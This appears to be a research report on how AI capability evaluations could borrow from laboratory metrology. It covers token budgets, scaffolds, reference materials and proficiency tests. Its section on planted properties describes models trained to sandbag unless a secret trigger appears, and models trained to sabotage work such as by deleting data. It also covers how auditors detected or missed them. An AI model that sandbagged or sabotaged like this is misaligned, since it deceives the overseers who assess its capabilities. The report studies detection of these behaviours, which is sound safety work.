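Evaluators usually limit an agent's budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Some of the best evidence on how much this limit matters comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which reran some of its private hacking tasks with far larger budgets, alongside Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, which nearly any attacker could afford.

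AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect using a model's 80% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. An official who saw only the small-budget figures would have badly underestimated these models.

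In other subjects, the gains from larger compute budgets vary more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than published tests typically allow. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The average gain was only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and scores also barely changed on HealthBench, which consists of medical questions.

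The gain in software engineering was small because published tests of SWE-Bench Pro already allow up to about 16 million tokens. By contrast, all six models stopped improving on HealthBench within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suspects that extra computing helps little where an agent cannot check its own work. The mathematics result is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

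In half of the runs, the software also told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, this nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget, from 8.3 points to 15.5. A hacker gets such feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails, but a student who wants help with an essay question does not.

### Scaffolds that suit one model and not another

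Scaffolds also affect scores. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks such as finding a fact on the web or in a file. At the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may have affected the comparison. For GPT-5.5, the gap at the same level was 6 points.

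Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. But at the harder level, with the spoiled runs left out, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a structured scaffold. A multi-agent scaffold outperformed a plain loop only in the Claude family. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar reversal in simulated customer service, where a scaffold that was joint best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. That result is tentative because each combination was tested on only 15 tasks.

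The best counter-evidence comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark and tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved two models' scores by only 0.9 and 1.7 points, and the third's by 7.5. For one model, the scaffold mainly changed token use, with twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. But the two models with stable scores were already solving at least 95% of the tasks, so their scores had little room to rise. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities care most about tasks that a model has only begun to solve.

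Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the problem across 22 benchmarks. They split the variation in scores into its sources, much as ISO 5725 does for laboratories, with the scaffold in the laboratory's place. The reliability of a ranking of models is:

reliability = M / (M + MS/s + MT/t + E/(s × t))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. MS is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, MT is the equivalent for tasks, and E is the remaining variance. The numbers of scaffolds and tasks are s and t. As an evaluator adds tasks, the MT and E terms approach zero, but MS/s does not change. With two scaffolds and MS as large as M, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

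Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks rank complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. For the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited similar tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10. A regulator who tests a product as sold, including its scaffold, can therefore rely on these rankings. They are less useful for assessing misuse, because an attacker who has the model can build a different scaffold. However, Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which absolute scores shifted but the ranking of agents held.

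### Conditions that go out of date

Until late 2025, a modest token limit was a reasonable way to save tokens, since most models got stuck early and wasted any extra. Newer models use the extra tokens well. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the rate of progress in hacking is about 60% higher with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. So the same limit that was fair to the models of early 2025 hides more of what newer models can do.

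An old model can also score higher when it is retested with better elicitation. Starace cites a forecasting study that gives Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 33% on a coding benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. The developer had not retrained the model in between, but a government that had cleared it on the lower score would have to reconsider. Tokens also get cheaper, so attackers with less money can afford attacks that were once too expensive for them.

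In hacking, the premises hold well enough that the conclusion is a practical problem. For medical questions, a fixed protocol with a small budget may measure close to a system's best performance.

### Comparable scoring and comparable generation

The Network's guidance deals with the conflict by separating how a model generates its answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be comparable, but the conditions for generating answers depend on the purpose of the test. Evaluators studying the effect of a particular prompt keep everything else constant. If they want to know what a model can do, they look for conditions that suit it, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about that model's ability.

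Chemists who test food for pesticide residues already prepare a fatty avocado differently from a lettuce, then measure both extracts against the same calibration. They also check how much pesticide each preparation recovers. The comparison with AI testing is weaker here, because evaluators have no equivalent measure of how much of a model's capability a prompt elicits.

Even making scores comparable takes work. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the best one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Dan and colleagues found 44 runs that the old grading software had failed because the agent had edited a file that the grader also needed to change. The repaired grader no longer fails runs for this reason.

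More generous test conditions can overstate a model's ability as well as reveal it, so some are hard to classify as either standard conditions or elicitation. Allowing internet access looks like elicitation, since any real attacker has it. But on an earlier version of the same benchmark, one model had copied the published solution from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes remained once the evaluators blocked the site.

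### Two institutes, one model, two scores

Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Institute A follows its standing protocol, which allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and counts 150 successes in 500 attempts, or 30%. Institute B uses the same scaffold and scoring but allows 40 million tokens per attempt, and counts 250 successes, or 50%. Their governments have agreed that a model needs extra safeguards if it succeeds in at least 40% of attempts, so the model would need them under B's result but not under A's.

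Neither institute has made a mistake. On AISI's hacking tasks, the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Going from 2.5 million to 40 million tokens takes four doublings, so the 20-point gap works out to five points per doubling. That is close to the rate in AISI's own illustration, in which a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million.

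The institutes can check this without running the model again. McFadyen and colleagues define the score at a given budget as the share of attempts in which the model found the answer within that budget. B's logs show when the model captured each flag, so B can count the flags captured within the first 2.5 million tokens. If there are about 150, the budget explains the whole gap. If there are 200, something else differs, perhaps how a provider serves the model. The check assumes that the agent wasn't told its token limit, since an agent told it has a small budget may work differently.

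*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.6% on a widely used coding benchmark in an open scaffold, and at 80.9% in its developer's own tests. The paper attributes such gaps to choices about prompts, candidate answers and computing.

### What evaluators could standardise instead

One option is to standardise the effort spent on getting the best performance from a model, but not the prompt. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, proposed an early procedure of this kind (METR, 2024). A team first works to improve the model's performance on practice tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks with a set token budget for each. The team may fix spurious failures, such as a broken tool, even during the final test, but may work on the model's real weaknesses only during practice.

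This comes close to a laboratory method, but two teams that follow it faithfully can still get different scores, because a gifted engineer may achieve more in three weeks than an average one. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. Effort is also hard to spread evenly across models. Starace notes that METR, in its work on time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others.

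The more promising reply is to report two scores, one from fixed conditions for comparing models, years and laboratories, and one from the institute's best effort for decisions about risk. AISI already does something like this, keeping a long-running series of hacking results at 2.5 million tokens per task and also testing with larger budgets. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) supports using fixed conditions for comparisons. It cites monitoring that found up to 11 to 15 points of variation from the scaffold alone on a coding benchmark, and recommends one locked scaffold when the aim is to compare models.

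A collaborative trial could validate only the fixed score, giving it repeatability and reproducibility figures. That score would still become less useful as models improved. Two models released in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeed nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's series, even with the small budget. Ministers and journalists might also quote the fixed score as if it were the limit of the model's ability. Printing it beside the best-performance score should help. At $10 an attempt, the extra computing for institute B's 500 attempts would cost about $5,000, far less than the engineers' time.

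McFadyen and colleagues would go further and report the whole curve of score against budget. Their working convention is to stop when the curve is nearly flat, meaning that a tenfold increase in budget would add less than one percentage point, judged by the last doubling. In the example, the last doubling added five points, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, so institute B stopped far too early.

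The convention is too fine for a test of this size, though. One point per tenfold increase is about 0.3 points per doubling, or one or two successes in 500 attempts, so luck could decide whether the curve counts as flat. Irregular's alternative is to find the budget at which each success costs least. That is sensible for planning a test, but an attacker with a valuable target would pay more. AISI is working on its own rule, the "minimum informative budget", based on whether more computing still lets a model complete new tasks. Any such rule covers only the scaffold in use, because a curve that is flat in one scaffold can climb again in a better one.

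### What a negative result means

A vet needs to know how accurate a test is to judge how likely a bird is to be infected despite a negative result. Suppose one bird in ten is infected, and the test detects 95% of infected birds and clears 99% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 birds, 5 infected ones and 891 healthy ones would test negative, so the chance that a bird with a negative result is infected is 5 in 896, or about 0.6%. If the test detected only half of the infected birds, the chance would be about 5%.

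If a model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 3%, but only for the scaffold, prompt and budget they used. Another 100 failed attempts under the same conditions would lower that bound, but they would not show whether the model could succeed with better elicitation, since every attempt would share the same weakness.

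Reporting a result honestly means stating the effort behind it. Instead of "the model cannot do this", a laboratory would write "two engineers worked on it for three weeks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, and it failed every time". *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes a legal duty for developers to declare that their elicitation was adequate and give reasons, with regulators halting development if the reasons are too weak. The paper concedes that many assumptions of this kind cannot yet be well justified, so applying the rule literally would stop a great deal of work. A duty to declare only the effort is easier to defend, and readers could at least compare that effort with what a plausible attacker would put in.

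Institutes may also be able to estimate roughly how sensitive their tests are. When vets have no perfect test, they often judge a quick one against a slower and better one. Institute A's protocol produced 150 successes and institute B's produced 250, so A's has a relative sensitivity of 60% for this model and these tasks. The true figure is probably lower, because B's curve was still rising. With such figures for a dozen models, an institute could report how much its routine test usually misses, but it couldn't guarantee that the next model would behave like those dozen.

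## Reference materials with a known answer

Validation shows that a method can work, but a laboratory may still get wrong results on a given day, for example because a technician is new or an instrument is ageing. To check whether the method is working, staff run it on a reference material with a known value.

The international vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a *reference material* as one that is uniform and stable enough in the property of interest and has been shown to be fit for its intended use. It need not have a known value. A laboratory can test the same unlabelled serum every week to see how much its results scatter, but it needs an assigned value to find out whether those results are all too high. Under JCGM's definition, a *certified reference material* also comes with a document from an authoritative body that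 gives the value, its uncertainty and its traceability. Traceability is an unbroken chain of comparisons that links the value to a recognised standard, with a stated uncertainty at each link.

### Peanut butter with a certificate

Moulds on peanuts can produce aflatoxins, which cause liver cancer. EU law set a maximum of 2.0 micrograms of aflatoxin B1 per kilogram of peanuts for direct human consumption. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre produced a peanut butter with a certified level just under that limit, at 1.77 ± 0.30 micrograms per kilogram (Buttinger, Harbeck and Josephs, 2008, *Certification of mass fractions of aflatoxin B1, B2, G1 and G2*).

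A contractor ground contaminated Chinese peanuts into a paste, mixed 35 kg of it with 170 kg of Argentinean paste, and sealed the mixture in cans under nitrogen. To check that the cans were alike, a laboratory tested 31 of them, about 2% of the batch, three times each. The differences between cans added only 1.8% to the uncertainty.

To test stability, the project team stored cans at −20 °C for up to 36 months, then moved them to −70 °C, the reference temperature, until the end of the study. A laboratory then measured all the cans together, so it could not mistake drift in its instrument for a change in the peanut butter. The team found no decline in the toxin but still allowed 4.8% for changes too small to detect.

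Eight laboratories then measured the toxin on three days. The team discarded data that failed its quality criteria, which left seven laboratories. Their average became the certified value, with an uncertainty of 6.3%. All the laboratories calibrated their instruments with the same solutions of pure aflatoxin, which the producers had made by weighing, so the chain of comparisons ends at the kilogram. This link added an uncertainty of 1.4%. The combined uncertainty is the square root of 1.8² + 4.8² + 6.3² + 1.4², or 8.2%. Doubling it for about 95% confidence gives the 0.30.

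Suppose a laboratory tests a can and gets 2.3, with an uncertainty of 0.3. Its result is 0.53 above the certified value. This is more than the combined uncertainty of the two values, √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, so the laboratory reads too high and would reject peanuts that meet the legal limit.

The contractor began processing the peanuts in January 2002, and the certification report came out in 2008. On that schedule, an AI reference material started when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 would be ready in 2028.

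### A unit in an ampoule

Some measurements can't be traced back to the kilogram. Vets diagnose brucellosis, a bacterial disease of cattle, by looking for antibodies in the animal's blood, but these are a mixture that no one can simply weigh. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) instead uses a reference serum that defines the unit by convention. WOAH's *Reference Reagents* lists this cattle serum, which is adjusted to 1,000 International Units per ampoule. The Animal and Plant Health Agency supplies it from Surrey, and other laboratories compare their own serums with it, so their measurements trace back to this serum.

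Supplies of this primary standard are small, so laboratories calibrate a secondary serum against it for routine work. For newer tests, the same agency supplies a set of three sera: a strong positive, a weak positive and a negative.

WOAH also specifies how a producer should establish the expected result of a new reagent. More than one person tests eight portions, three times each, on four days, for a total of 96 measurements. Negative material must come from a source with no history of infection or vaccination. WOAH (2026) calls such reagents essential for quality control and for comparing laboratories, since an organiser can score each laboratory against the expected result.

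### Frozen open-weight models

The closest AI equivalent to a reference material like canned peanut butter is an open-weight model, a file of numbers that anyone can download and keep. Two institutes can confirm that they hold identical copies by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the file. The file doesn't decay, and no one has to test 31 copies to check that they match.

Identical copies of a model can still produce slightly different outputs when they are run. Servers process several requests at once, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the other requests in a batch can slightly change a model's output, as can the chip that handles the request. In WOAH's scheme of 96 measurements, perfect copying would remove the differences between portions but leave those between days, operators and machines. A reference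 model therefore needs to come with its software and a description of suitable hardware.

A frozen model also has no true score independent of the scaffold, the token budget and the prompts. Chemists call such quantities operationally defined, and IAS (2021), an accreditation body, gives crude fibre in food as an example. Results are comparable only if they come from the same procedure.

A reference laboratory could still usefully certify that a named open model, in a named scaffold with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, give or take 3 points. An institute that got 18% would know that something was wrong with its set-up before it tested anything important. With such a certificate for LLaMA 65B, evaluators would have quickly noticed the 15-point gap between harnesses.

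The laboratory could not certify the most that the model can do. Better elicitation keeps raising the scores of old models, so the certified value would go out of date even though the file had not changed. The choice of model also matters. The peanut butter is useful to inspectors because its value of 1.77 is close to the legal limit of 2.0. A laboratory can't use a weak model that fails every difficult task to check whether a test works near the level at which a government would demand safeguards.

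### Models that change without notice

Many of the models that governments most want to test are available only through an API, which lets a program send requests to a company's servers, so the evaluator never has a copy of the model. Ordinary software components come with version numbers, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models can change the weights, safety policies or serving equipment while keeping the same address and version name. Their reasons are often innocent, such as the safety updates and cost savings mentioned in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

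Chauvin and colleagues measured how often this happens. Before a model picks each fragment of text, it assigns a probability to every possible fragment, and some providers return a few of these probabilities. Once an hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities for the first fragment of the reply. They looked for sudden shifts from one day to the next. The method costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory trials it could detect a single step of extra training.

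They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the 189 models, a rate of 0.86 changes per model per year. If changes came at random at that rate, about one in five hosted models would change during a three-month trial between laboratories, and more than nine in ten would change during the 36 months that the peanut butter was kept in the freezer.

The suspected changes are unconfirmed because almost no provider would discuss them. Two didn't reply, and two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only on models whose providers return probabilities, about 23% of the hosted models the researchers could reach through one large gateway. But the researchers set a high threshold for reporting a change, so they may well have missed small ones.

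Surprisingly, 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. The hosted versions changed even though the files of the same name on the evaluators' own disks did not. An institute that wants to use an open model as a reference material therefore has to run it on its own machines.

Providers also differ greatly in how often their hosted models change. Chauvin and colleagues found nine changes among 14 models hosted by Fireworks and none among OpenAI's 19. At the average rate, OpenAI's models would have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 400. So a company can apparently keep a hosted model unchanged.

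Archived versions of closed models are therefore a reasonable candidate. To be stable, the archive would have to include the weights and everything else that shapes the output, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. In three incidents in 2025, someone altered the system prompt of the chatbot Grok as deployed on X. For uniformity, every institute would have to use the same archived deployment. The known value would again be a score under a fixed procedure.

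Without an archive, two institutes that disagree about a hosted model can't tell whether one of them made a mistake or the model changed between their tests. A food laboratory in this position would test a can it had kept back. An AI evaluator can only run a change detector, which shows that the model may have changed but can't restore the earlier version.

### Labelled transcripts and solved tasks

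The eight peanut butter laboratories received aflatoxin solutions, which checked only the instrument, and peanut butter, which also checked how well they extracted the toxin from the food. Some reference materials for AI would likewise check only part of the test.

An institute could, for example, make a reference material from several hundred recorded transcripts of models at work. Experts would label which ones contain cheating, and the institute would check how well an automated grader's output matches their labels. The text files are stable and uniform, but the labels are less reliable, even though *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that human evaluation has long been considered the gold standard. If two experts agree on only 90% of the transcripts, the labels can't show whether a grader that matches them 93% of the time is better than one that matches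 them 91% of the time.

A grader's overall agreement with experts can also be misleading. If 20 of 400 transcripts contain cheating, a grader that never reports cheating will agree with the experts 95% of the time. In the certificate for such a collection, the laboratory should therefore ask users to report both the share of cheating that the grader catches and the share of honest work that it passes.

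Tasks with a known solution check a different part of the apparatus. For a Capture the Flag task, an institute can write a script that performs the correct steps and retrieves the flag. If the script fails, the target computer is broken, and a model's failure there is not evidence that it lacks the skill. A working script proves that the task is solvable but doesn't measure the model's ability. Anyone can copy the whole task as a container image, but that doesn't guarantee uniform results. The UK AI Security Institute had to leave 22 of 100 hacking challenges out of one exercise because those challenges needed internet access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a game of tic-tac-toe gave significantly different results on machines with different computing resources.

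### Models with planted properties

Researchers can also create a known answer by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and recording what they did. They then give the model to testers who haven't seen the record. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

Taylor and colleagues describe an exercise on sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do by scoring lower than it could. The AI Security Institute set two of its own teams against each other. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one set of tasks unless the input contained a secret trigger. To prove that it was sandbagging, each of these two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on such a set with the trigger. The other three were benign, and their scores had to stay within five points of the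 original models' scores.

A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal workings. It also had a small model it knew was clean.

They classified only one of the five models correctly. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three benign models. The model they missed was the only one they were confident should be deployed. One of the benign models was in effect a copy of the clean model they had been given for comparison, yet they put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%, which is like a food laboratory reporting toxin in its own blank sample.

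The blue team next received 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Its most useful technique was to train a model on one correct worked example and see whether its score jumped. This exposed the underperformer the team had missed and helped clear one benign model. The underperformer the team had caught earlier held back only on hacking tasks, and the team ran out of time to try the technique on those. Its suspicion of that model fell to 49%, and it ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

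Anthropic's exercise a month later went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models in invented situations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were which.

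| Exercise | Planted models found | Benign models cleared | Time for human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, without training the models | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 160 person-hours |
| AI Security Institute, with training | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 80 more person-hours |
| Anthropic | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 hours |

Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The automated agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but this evidence was lost among thousands of other transcripts when it wrote its summary. An institute that relied on the summary would have passed two saboteurs. Testing with samples whose answers are known should reveal this kind of fault.

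The results differ mostly because the samples did. Anthropic's saboteurs made no effort to hide, whereas the British red team tried to defeat the testers. In veterinary terms, Anthropic supplied strong positives and the AI Security Institute weak ones. A laboratory needs both, as in the set of brucellosis sera. There were also very few planted models. When testers find one of two, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

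*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a proper panel, with 56 released models built by planting 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, giving 896 trials per set. An agent can also start each trial with no memory of earlier ones, whereas a human team can't repeat the test once it has learned the answers.

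The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% using the best tool. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the panel of models.

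Planted models can also test graders. Treutlein and colleagues used two graders. One looked for subtle flaws and found some even in the benign models, while the other, stricter one found no clear sabotage in them. In the British exercise, an automated analyst reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in a benign model, partly because the model's score was suspiciously close to 50%. However, the known answer is whether a model is a saboteur, not whether each of its transcripts contains sabotage. A saboteur does honest work much of the time, so a grader that finds nothing wrong in one of its transcripts may be right.

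### How far the known answer reaches

Food chemists worry that a reference material may not behave like a real sample. For example, toxin stirred into clean peanut butter may be easier to extract than toxin that a mould has produced inside the nut. The Joint Research Centre avoided this problem by starting with naturally contaminated peanuts.

Models with planted behaviours are like chemical samples with the test substance added artificially, and they may be easier or harder to catch than natural cases. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes only a small part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that had come to sandbag by itself might reveal this in its written reasoning, which would make their planted models harder to catch. A chemist would settle the question by testing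 natural and artificial samples side by side, but evaluators seem to have hardly any confirmed natural cases of sandbagging to use.

For one of its underperformers, the red team knew for certain that the model was holding back, but not by how much. The secret trigger raised the model's score on hacking tasks by 13 points, which seemed to restore its full ability. Training on a single worked example later raised the score by about 35 points. The extra gain may be partly new learning, since the same technique sometimes improved benign models too. Planted models are therefore sound reference materials for testing whether a property is present, but poor ones for measuring a quantity.

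Nobody has a certified value for a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. The National Physical Laboratory's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* proposes that metrology institutes extend traceability to AI, partly through quality-assured benchmark datasets built from calibrated measurements. This could work well for software that reads heart traces or mammograms, two areas in which the laboratory has projects, because an instrument produced the data, whereas a hacking score does not come from an instrument.

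Averaging several institutes' results would not make up for the lack of a known answer. The peanut butter laboratories used three different extraction solvents, so a weakness in one solvent was unlikely to affect every laboratory. AI institutes, however, may share the same weaknesses in elicitation. If seven institutes all underestimate a system's capabilities for this reason, their average will also be too low.

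Institutes could follow the more modest example of the brucellosis serum and agree that one frozen model, run under one written procedure, marks a fixed point on the scale. They would report other models' results relative to it, making British and American figures comparable without anyone claiming to know a true value. The scale would be cruder than the serum's. A technician can dilute a strong serum until it matches a weak one, but a model that is better than the reference model at finding software flaws and worse at exploiting them doesn't simply have more or less of one ability. Regulators would also need separate evidence to decide which level is dangerous.

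The reference model would have to be replaced as AI models improved. This also has a precedent in the cattle serum that WOAH lists, which dates from the 1960s and is already the Second International Standard. AI institutes would need to replace their reference models much faster, and to run each new one alongside the old one while the old one could still fail some of the tasks.

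## Proficiency tests between laboratories

A certified sample can expose a bias like laboratory B's in the apple purée trial, but people tend to take extra care when they know the right answer. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories without the answer and scores each result against a common value. Each laboratory uses its usual method because the purpose is to assess the laboratories, whereas in a collaborative trial they all use the same method so that the method itself can be assessed.

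### How a round works

The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets out what organisers must do to run proficiency tests competently and impartially, and its companion ISO 13528 gives the statistical methods.

The organiser prepares one batch of material, divides it into portions, and tests a few to check that the portions are alike and will stay stable until the deadline. Each laboratory receives coded portions, handles them like routine samples, and reports its results without consulting the others.

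To score the results, the organiser needs an assigned value, which counts as the correct answer. Sometimes this follows from how the organiser made the sample, for instance by adding a measured amount of a drug to clean blood plasma. Otherwise the organiser can measure the sample with a better method than the participants have, or use a consensus of their results, such as the median. Each result x then gets a z-score:

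z = (x − assigned value) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, which reflects how much deviation the organiser will tolerate. A z-score is satisfactory if its absolute value is at most 2, questionable if it is between 2 and 3, and unsatisfactory if it is 3 or more. If a competent laboratory's results are normally distributed around the assigned value with a standard deviation of σ, about one in twenty of its z-scores will fall outside ±2 by chance, but only about three in a thousand will fall outside ±3. A questionable score is therefore treated as a warning and an unsatisfactory one as a reason for action.

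The international protocol for these tests recommends a fixed σ that reflects the precision the work requires, as *Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing Program* explains. *Korean Proficiency Tests for Pesticide Residues in Rice*, for example, set σ at 25% of the assigned value. If an organiser instead calculated σ from the scatter of the results, laboratories that all measured badly would all get good scores.

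Some organisers also calculate a zeta score, as in *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests*. This score is the same deviation divided by the combined uncertainty of the assigned value and the laboratory's result. If a laboratory has a bad z-score but a good zeta score, its result is inaccurate but its stated uncertainty is large enough to account for the error. A laboratory with a good z-score and a bad zeta score is accurate enough for the job but has understated its uncertainty.

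Participants see one another's scores only under code numbers, and poor performers have to find out what went wrong. *Implementation of a reference standard and proficiency testing programme* describes a network that monitors resistance to malaria drugs and grades its laboratories over several samples. Performance on a drug is satisfactory if more than 80% of the z-scores are between -2 and 2. If more than 20% are above 3 or below -3, the laboratory is told to investigate every aspect of the bad results. In food control, Article 101 of Regulation (EU) 2017/625 requires national reference laboratories to follow up the comparative tests they organise.

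Laboratories that test for salmonella usually report only whether they found it, so organisers count correct answers instead of calculating z-scores. In 2025, 34 of 35 national reference laboratories performed well on samples of chicken faeces and one performed moderately, according to RIVM, the Dutch public health institute that hosts the EU reference laboratory for salmonella. These laboratories must take part. In a 2021 round on identifying strains, they named 98% of the strains correctly, and one laboratory needed a follow-up study (*EURL-Salmonella ringonderzoek typering 2021*).

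### Milk and egg in cookies

*Food Allergen Quantitative Risk Assessment at a Crossroads* (Cubero-Leon, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a round that went well for one allergen and badly for another. Staff at the Joint Research Centre baked cookies containing skimmed milk powder and egg powder, ground them in liquid nitrogen and sealed the powder in five-gram sachets. They tested ten sachets twice each to check that the batch was uniform. Twenty laboratories then had eight weeks to measure the total milk protein and egg protein.

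For milk, the organisers used their own reference method, based on mass spectrometry, to get an assigned value of 20.9 milligrams per kilogram. They set σ at 25% of that, or 5.2. The assigned value had a standard uncertainty of 1.65, slightly more than the 0.3σ that organisers usually treat as negligible, so they added it to the denominator:

z′ = (x − 20.9) / √(5.2² + 1.65²) = (x − 20.9) / 5.5

A laboratory that reported 15 would have scored −1.1. By this measure, 80% of the laboratories were satisfactory and one was unsatisfactory. In a similar round in 2018, the antibody kits that most laboratories use read 40% too low on average. In the new round the bias was 4%. Cubero-Leon and colleagues think it may have fallen because some kit makers issued new instructions and laboratories revalidated their methods between the rounds.

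The laboratories' results for egg were between 31% and 96% below the reference value of 10 milligrams per kilogram. Baking alters egg proteins so that they dissolve less easily and the antibodies in many kits no longer bind to them. The laboratories' consensus was 3 milligrams per kilogram. If the organisers had used it as the assigned value, they would have missed that nearly all the laboratories were wrong.

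### Eight institutes and one frozen model

In a constructed AI example, an organiser gives eight institutes the same frozen model and the same 100 tasks, and each institute reports the percentage of tasks the model solved. The median, 61.5, becomes the assigned value, and σ is 5.

| Institute | Score (%) | z |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | −0.1 |
| B | 63 | +0.3 |
| C | 58 | −0.7 |
| D | 64 | +0.5 |
| E | 60 | −0.3 |
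| F | 62 | +0.1 |
| G | 45 | −3.3 |
| H | 63 | +0.3 |

Institute G's result is unsatisfactory. The organiser uses the median because G's result would have lowered the mean to 59.5. G's staff would start by checking their logs, and might find that the software cut off long answers or that some of the target computers never started. After fixing the fault, they would test a second frozen model, since they now know the expected result for this one.

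σ should be 5 because a model that solves a task today may fail it tomorrow, which limits how strict the organiser can be. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 of the 100 tasks, and always solves or always fails the rest. Each uncertain task has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total has a variance of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With σ = 2, an institute's result would be questionable if it was more than four points out, and about one careful institute in four would be that far out by luck alone. With σ = 5, the limit would be ten points, and about one in 200 would exceed it by luck.

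ISO 13528 advises organisers to keep this random error below 0.3σ, which is 1.5 points here. Averaging six attempts at each task would reduce it to 1.4. Ten attempts would reduce it to 1.1 and let the organiser lower σ to just under 4. Setting σ too high is also a mistake. With σ = 10, institute G would score −1.7 and pass, and its government would go on believing that the model is much weaker than it is.

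### November 2024: three institutes, one model

The Network has run three joint exercises. The pilot took place in October and November 2024, before the founding meeting in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The British and American scores had margins of about half a point, so chance was not a plausible explanation for the differences. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples first, and Singapore and the US had used the same eight. The institutes exchanged code and logs, and traced the differences to token limits and to the way their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's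 corrected score was 96.2%.

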